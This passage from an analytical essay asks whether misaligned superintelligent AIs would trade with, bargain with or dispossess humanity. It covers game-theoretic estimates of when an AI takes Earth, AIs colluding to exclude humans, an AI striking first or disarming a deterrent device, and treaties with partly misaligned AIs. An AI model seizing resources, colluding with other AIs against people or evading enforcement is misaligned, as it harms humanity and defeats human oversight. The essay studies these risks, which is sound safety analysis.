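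The AIs could escape it with an agreement that each could check and enforce. If both kept feeding people, each would still have an even chance of winning, and the delay would lose them between 45 and 90 trillionths of the reachable universe. They could do even better by dividing the universe without a war. AIs may be better than people at making such agreements, for example if they can inspect each other's code, but one commenter pointed out that coordination is hard for anyone.

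An agreement between AIs would remove their reason to race, but it might not protect people. A commenter suggested that AIs could agree to split the universe, along with whatever they gained from dismantling the biosphere, and "forget to include humanity in negotiations". Another compared AIs to the colonial powers, which constantly fought one another while conquering everyone else. People would have a better chance if even one AI wanted them to survive, because the others would give up very little by agreeing.

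### What comparative advantage leaves out

People might also hope to pay for their place on Earth by trading with the AIs. Economists have a well-known reason to think that the weaker side can gain from trade, called comparative advantage. Yudkowsky's 2024 thread explains it with two imaginary countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns. Freedonia is faster at making both:

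| | Time for 10 hotdogs | Time for 15 buns | Total without trade | Total with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours | 26 hours | 25 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours | 50 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia could make 22.5 buns in the time it takes to make ten hotdogs. Sylvania could make only 15 buns in the time it takes to make ten hotdogs, so it gives up fewer buns for each hotdog. Freedonia therefore spends 8 hours making 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 hotdogs that would have taken it 9 hours to make. Sylvania spends 15 hours making those hotdogs and gets buns that would have taken it 20, so the trade saves Freedonia one hour and Sylvania five.

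The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians keep their land and go on working. Suppose Freedonia could instead take the land and use it to support its own workers, who could make almost 58 hotdogs and 58 buns in the same 50 hours. Conquest would then give Freedonia 50 hours of more productive work, while trade saves it one hour. If these are the only choices, Freedonia gains more from conquest unless the war takes more than 49 hours of work.

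The same reasoning applies to sunlight. By the earlier estimate, growing one person's food takes about 10 kilowatts of light. Solar panels could turn that light into 2 kilowatts of electricity, enough to run two of today's best AI chips. An AI that wanted only to trade would leave the light to the person if their work was worth more to it than the chips' work. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could use sunlight to make more of what a superintelligence wanted than it could make itself.

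He uses horses as an example of what happens to workers who can't meet that standard. Horses could still pull carts after cars and lorries arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Soares points out that many of the remaining horses are alive because people like them, a motive an indifferent AI would not have.

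The economist Garett Jones suggests that today's large differences in power are evidence against an AI catastrophe. Powerful people and countries mostly trade with weaker ones instead of destroying them, so a superintelligence might do the same. A LessWrong post called *agi and war* replies that people are now the most valuable part of the economy, and most of the value of production goes to them. A conqueror who killed the workers would destroy much of what made the country worth taking. If AIs did the work, they would lose much less by killing people, and the land and sunlight would be just as useful.

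Yudkowsky gives the European conquest of the Americas as an example. Europeans could have gained from trading with Native Americans, but they could gain more by taking the land, so the gains from trade didn't protect the people who lived there.

### Settling instead of fighting

Even an AI that gained nothing from trade might prefer a settlement to a war. Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI models, argues that both sides usually lose more and risk more by fighting than by compromising, so two rational sides that understand their chances should be able to find a deal they both prefer to war. He doesn't assume that AIs will share human values. Economists often model people, companies and countries as caring only about themselves, and those models still don't predict constant war.

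In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein explains the standard version of this argument. Suppose two sides are equally likely to win a war that would destroy 20 percent of what they are fighting over. Each expects to get 40 percent on average, half of the remaining 80 percent. Any division that gives each side more than 40 percent is therefore better for both than war.

A similar calculation shows when an AI would let people keep Earth. Suppose that in a war the AI would lose all its resources in space if it lost, and would suffer some damage even if it won. Its expected cost of conflict is then

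C = D + q(S + E)

Here D is the damage the AI suffers either way, q is its chance of losing, S is what it owns in space, and E is what Earth is worth to it. The AI does better by leaving Earth to people as long as C is greater than E. The table shows how this changes as the AI grows stronger, with Earth always worth 10 units:

| | Resources in space | Chance of losing | Damage | Expected cost | Leaves Earth to people? |
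|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 40% | 5 | 13 | Yes |
| Later | 100 | 3% | 2 | 5.3 | No |
| Much later | 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

The early AI has little to lose in space, but its chance of losing a war is too high for it to risk one. By the last row, it has a million units at stake but almost no chance of defeat. If people could somehow keep a one-in-10,000 chance of winning, the AI's expected loss in that row would rise to about 100 units, and it would leave Earth alone.

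Even if taking Earth became worthwhile for an AI, it would not have to kill everyone. In the second row, it would do better to offer people up to 5.3 of Earth's 10 units than to fight for all 10. In the last row, it would offer at most half a unit. Even if Barnett is right that AIs will prefer to settle, people could end up with very little.

A critic who answered Barnett on Substack argues that people can't bargain for more than the AI would spend or lose by getting rid of them. The critic thinks that amount could be small, since an AI could spread a disease or destroy food supplies, and doubts that people could raise it enough even by threatening to use every nuclear weapon on Earth. Barnett puts the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5 percent, if AI transforms the economy this century.

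The terms also depend on when people receive their share. Barnett has argued that people could be far richer than today with 0.01 percent of the universe, which would be about two million galaxies by Ord's estimate of how many are reachable. But 0.01 percent of Earth's land is roughly the area of Connecticut. Farms now cover about a third of the land, and the critic thinks it would take many years before people could manage with much less. People would need enough farmland to avoid starving before they received the galaxies.

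Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He thinks bargaining models don't usefully apply to a much stronger AI, just as they don't apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting. Barnett thinks the models still apply when power is very unequal. The formula does still work in the last row of the table, but the settlement it predicts is close to nothing.

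Barnett's better answer is that AIs will need laws to protect them from one another. He compares AIs stealing from humans to confiscating the wealth of everyone over 80, which would make younger people wonder whether they were next. Older AIs might likewise worry about newer ones, and so support property rights that also protected humans. This could work if many AIs had to rely on the same laws. But AIs could agree to respect only one another's property, much as European powers often recognised one another's claims in the Americas while ignoring those of the people already living there.

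### Earth for people and space for AIs

The simplest settlement would give Earth to people and the rest of the solar system to AIs. An online essay, *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium*, argues that this could happen without much negotiation. It predicts that a superintelligence would want resources that people can't use or even understand. The AI would move to orbital platforms or asteroids, for example, while people went back to trading mainly with one another. Eventually, it might seem to them as if superintelligence had never happened. The essay warns that trying to keep the AI inside the human economy would turn a peaceful separation into a fight.

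One critic asked why people would survive while the AI was still working out what it needed. The critic suggested that it might block the Sun for a year or ten to get more computing power, and use that power to learn how to do without Earth. The author agreed that the transition "would be extremely dangerous" and that survival was not guaranteed. Another critic said that an AI would probably need ordinary matter and energy to satisfy even strange new wants, since people's more sophisticated wants have led to a great deal of farming and mining. The author replied that people only had to make Earth slightly harder to take apart than everything else "to buy time". This is the same postponement as in Hotz's argument.

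The separation would also be incomplete. The author says the AI would watch people from a distance and make sure they stayed within agreed boundaries. If people tried to build another superintelligence to serve their own economy, the first AI would start to see them as a threat, so peace would depend on people never building one. The first critic concluded that people would do better not to build superintelligence at all. The author agreed, but thought someone would almost certainly build one by accident.

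People could deliberately try to get AIs to settle away from Earth. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested moving data centres, mining and factories into space, so that AIs would have less reason to fight over the only planet where people can live. Showing AIs that they could live more easily off Earth might also make an uncertain war less attractive. The commenter thought AIs might be willing to spend a thousand years building towards this, but that timescale would suit only very patient AIs with no rivals.

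Goldstein's work offers some support for a physical border between AIs and people. He draws on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that countries limit wars by stopping at obvious lines, such as a coast or the use of nuclear weapons. AIs and people have few such lines, partly because many data centres are in or near cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. The edge of space would be at least as easy to recognise, and an attack on machines beyond it would endanger far fewer people.

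But giving AIs the whole of space would make them much stronger. Goldstein notes that countries find it especially hard to bargain over land that brings a military advantage, such as the Golan Heights, because whoever gets it can demand more later. If people covered nearly all of Earth's land with solar panels, they would have about 5,000 terawatts. An AI that captured the Sun's whole output would have about 75 billion times as much. A border could reduce conflict in the early years, but the AI would eventually have enough resources to ignore it.

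### What would make either side keep the deal

To reach a deal, the two sides would have to roughly agree on each side's chance of winning a war. Suppose the AI thinks it has a 99 percent chance of winning, while people think they have a 50 percent chance. Those chances add up to 149 percent, so no division could give both sides as much as they expect from fighting, unless the war would destroy at least about a third of what they are fighting over. Goldstein expects disagreements like this because AI capabilities are hard to measure and no war between AIs and people has ever happened. Either side might also bluff about its chances of winning.

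Even if both sides agreed on the AI's chance of winning, that chance would change. *Agenda*, a proposal for making deals with partly misaligned AIs, describes an AI with a 20 percent chance of taking over the world that offers not to try in return for 20 percent of the resources. If the developers then reveal defences that cut its chance to 5 percent, its share falls too. In another example, an AI with a 99.9 percent chance of success asks for 99.9 percent of the reachable universe. The remaining 0.1 percent would be about 20 million galaxies, far more than people could expect from a war they would almost certainly lose.

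People who gave an AI a 20 percent share today would have to expect it to ask for 99.9 percent once it was stronger. That gives them a reason to attack its data centres while they still have a good chance of winning, and gives the AI a reason to strike first. Israel acted on a similar fear in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AIs improve, but such a limit would be hard to agree on because, like an off switch, it is itself a bargain over power.

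*Agenda* suggests several ways to make promises more believable, including a record of kept agreements, property held by a third party, and giving each side a way to hurt the other. An AI has reason to protect its reputation only while it expects to need it. An AI about to take Earth would have little more need for people's trust, though it might still want other AIs to trust it.

People could also build a device that would automatically destroy some of the AI's property if it broke the deal. In the last row of the table, the AI would keep the peace if it expected to lose more than another 9.5 units. But it would have many years to disarm the device or move its property out of reach.

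The AI could instead build a guardian, a separate AI that wanted to uphold the treaty for its own sake and was strong enough to do so. But one of Barnett's critics asked how people could tell a genuine safeguard from a trick. Checking the guardian's goals would take much the same skills people would have needed to avoid building a misaligned AI in the first place.

The AI would have reason to distrust people too. *Agenda* points out that humanity is not a single agent, so nobody can promise on its behalf that no company or government will ever build another superintelligence. A treaty could ban it, but the AI would need inspectors in chip factories and data centres to be confident that everyone was obeying. If people refused inspections, the AI would have to rely on a promise that any one of many groups could break.
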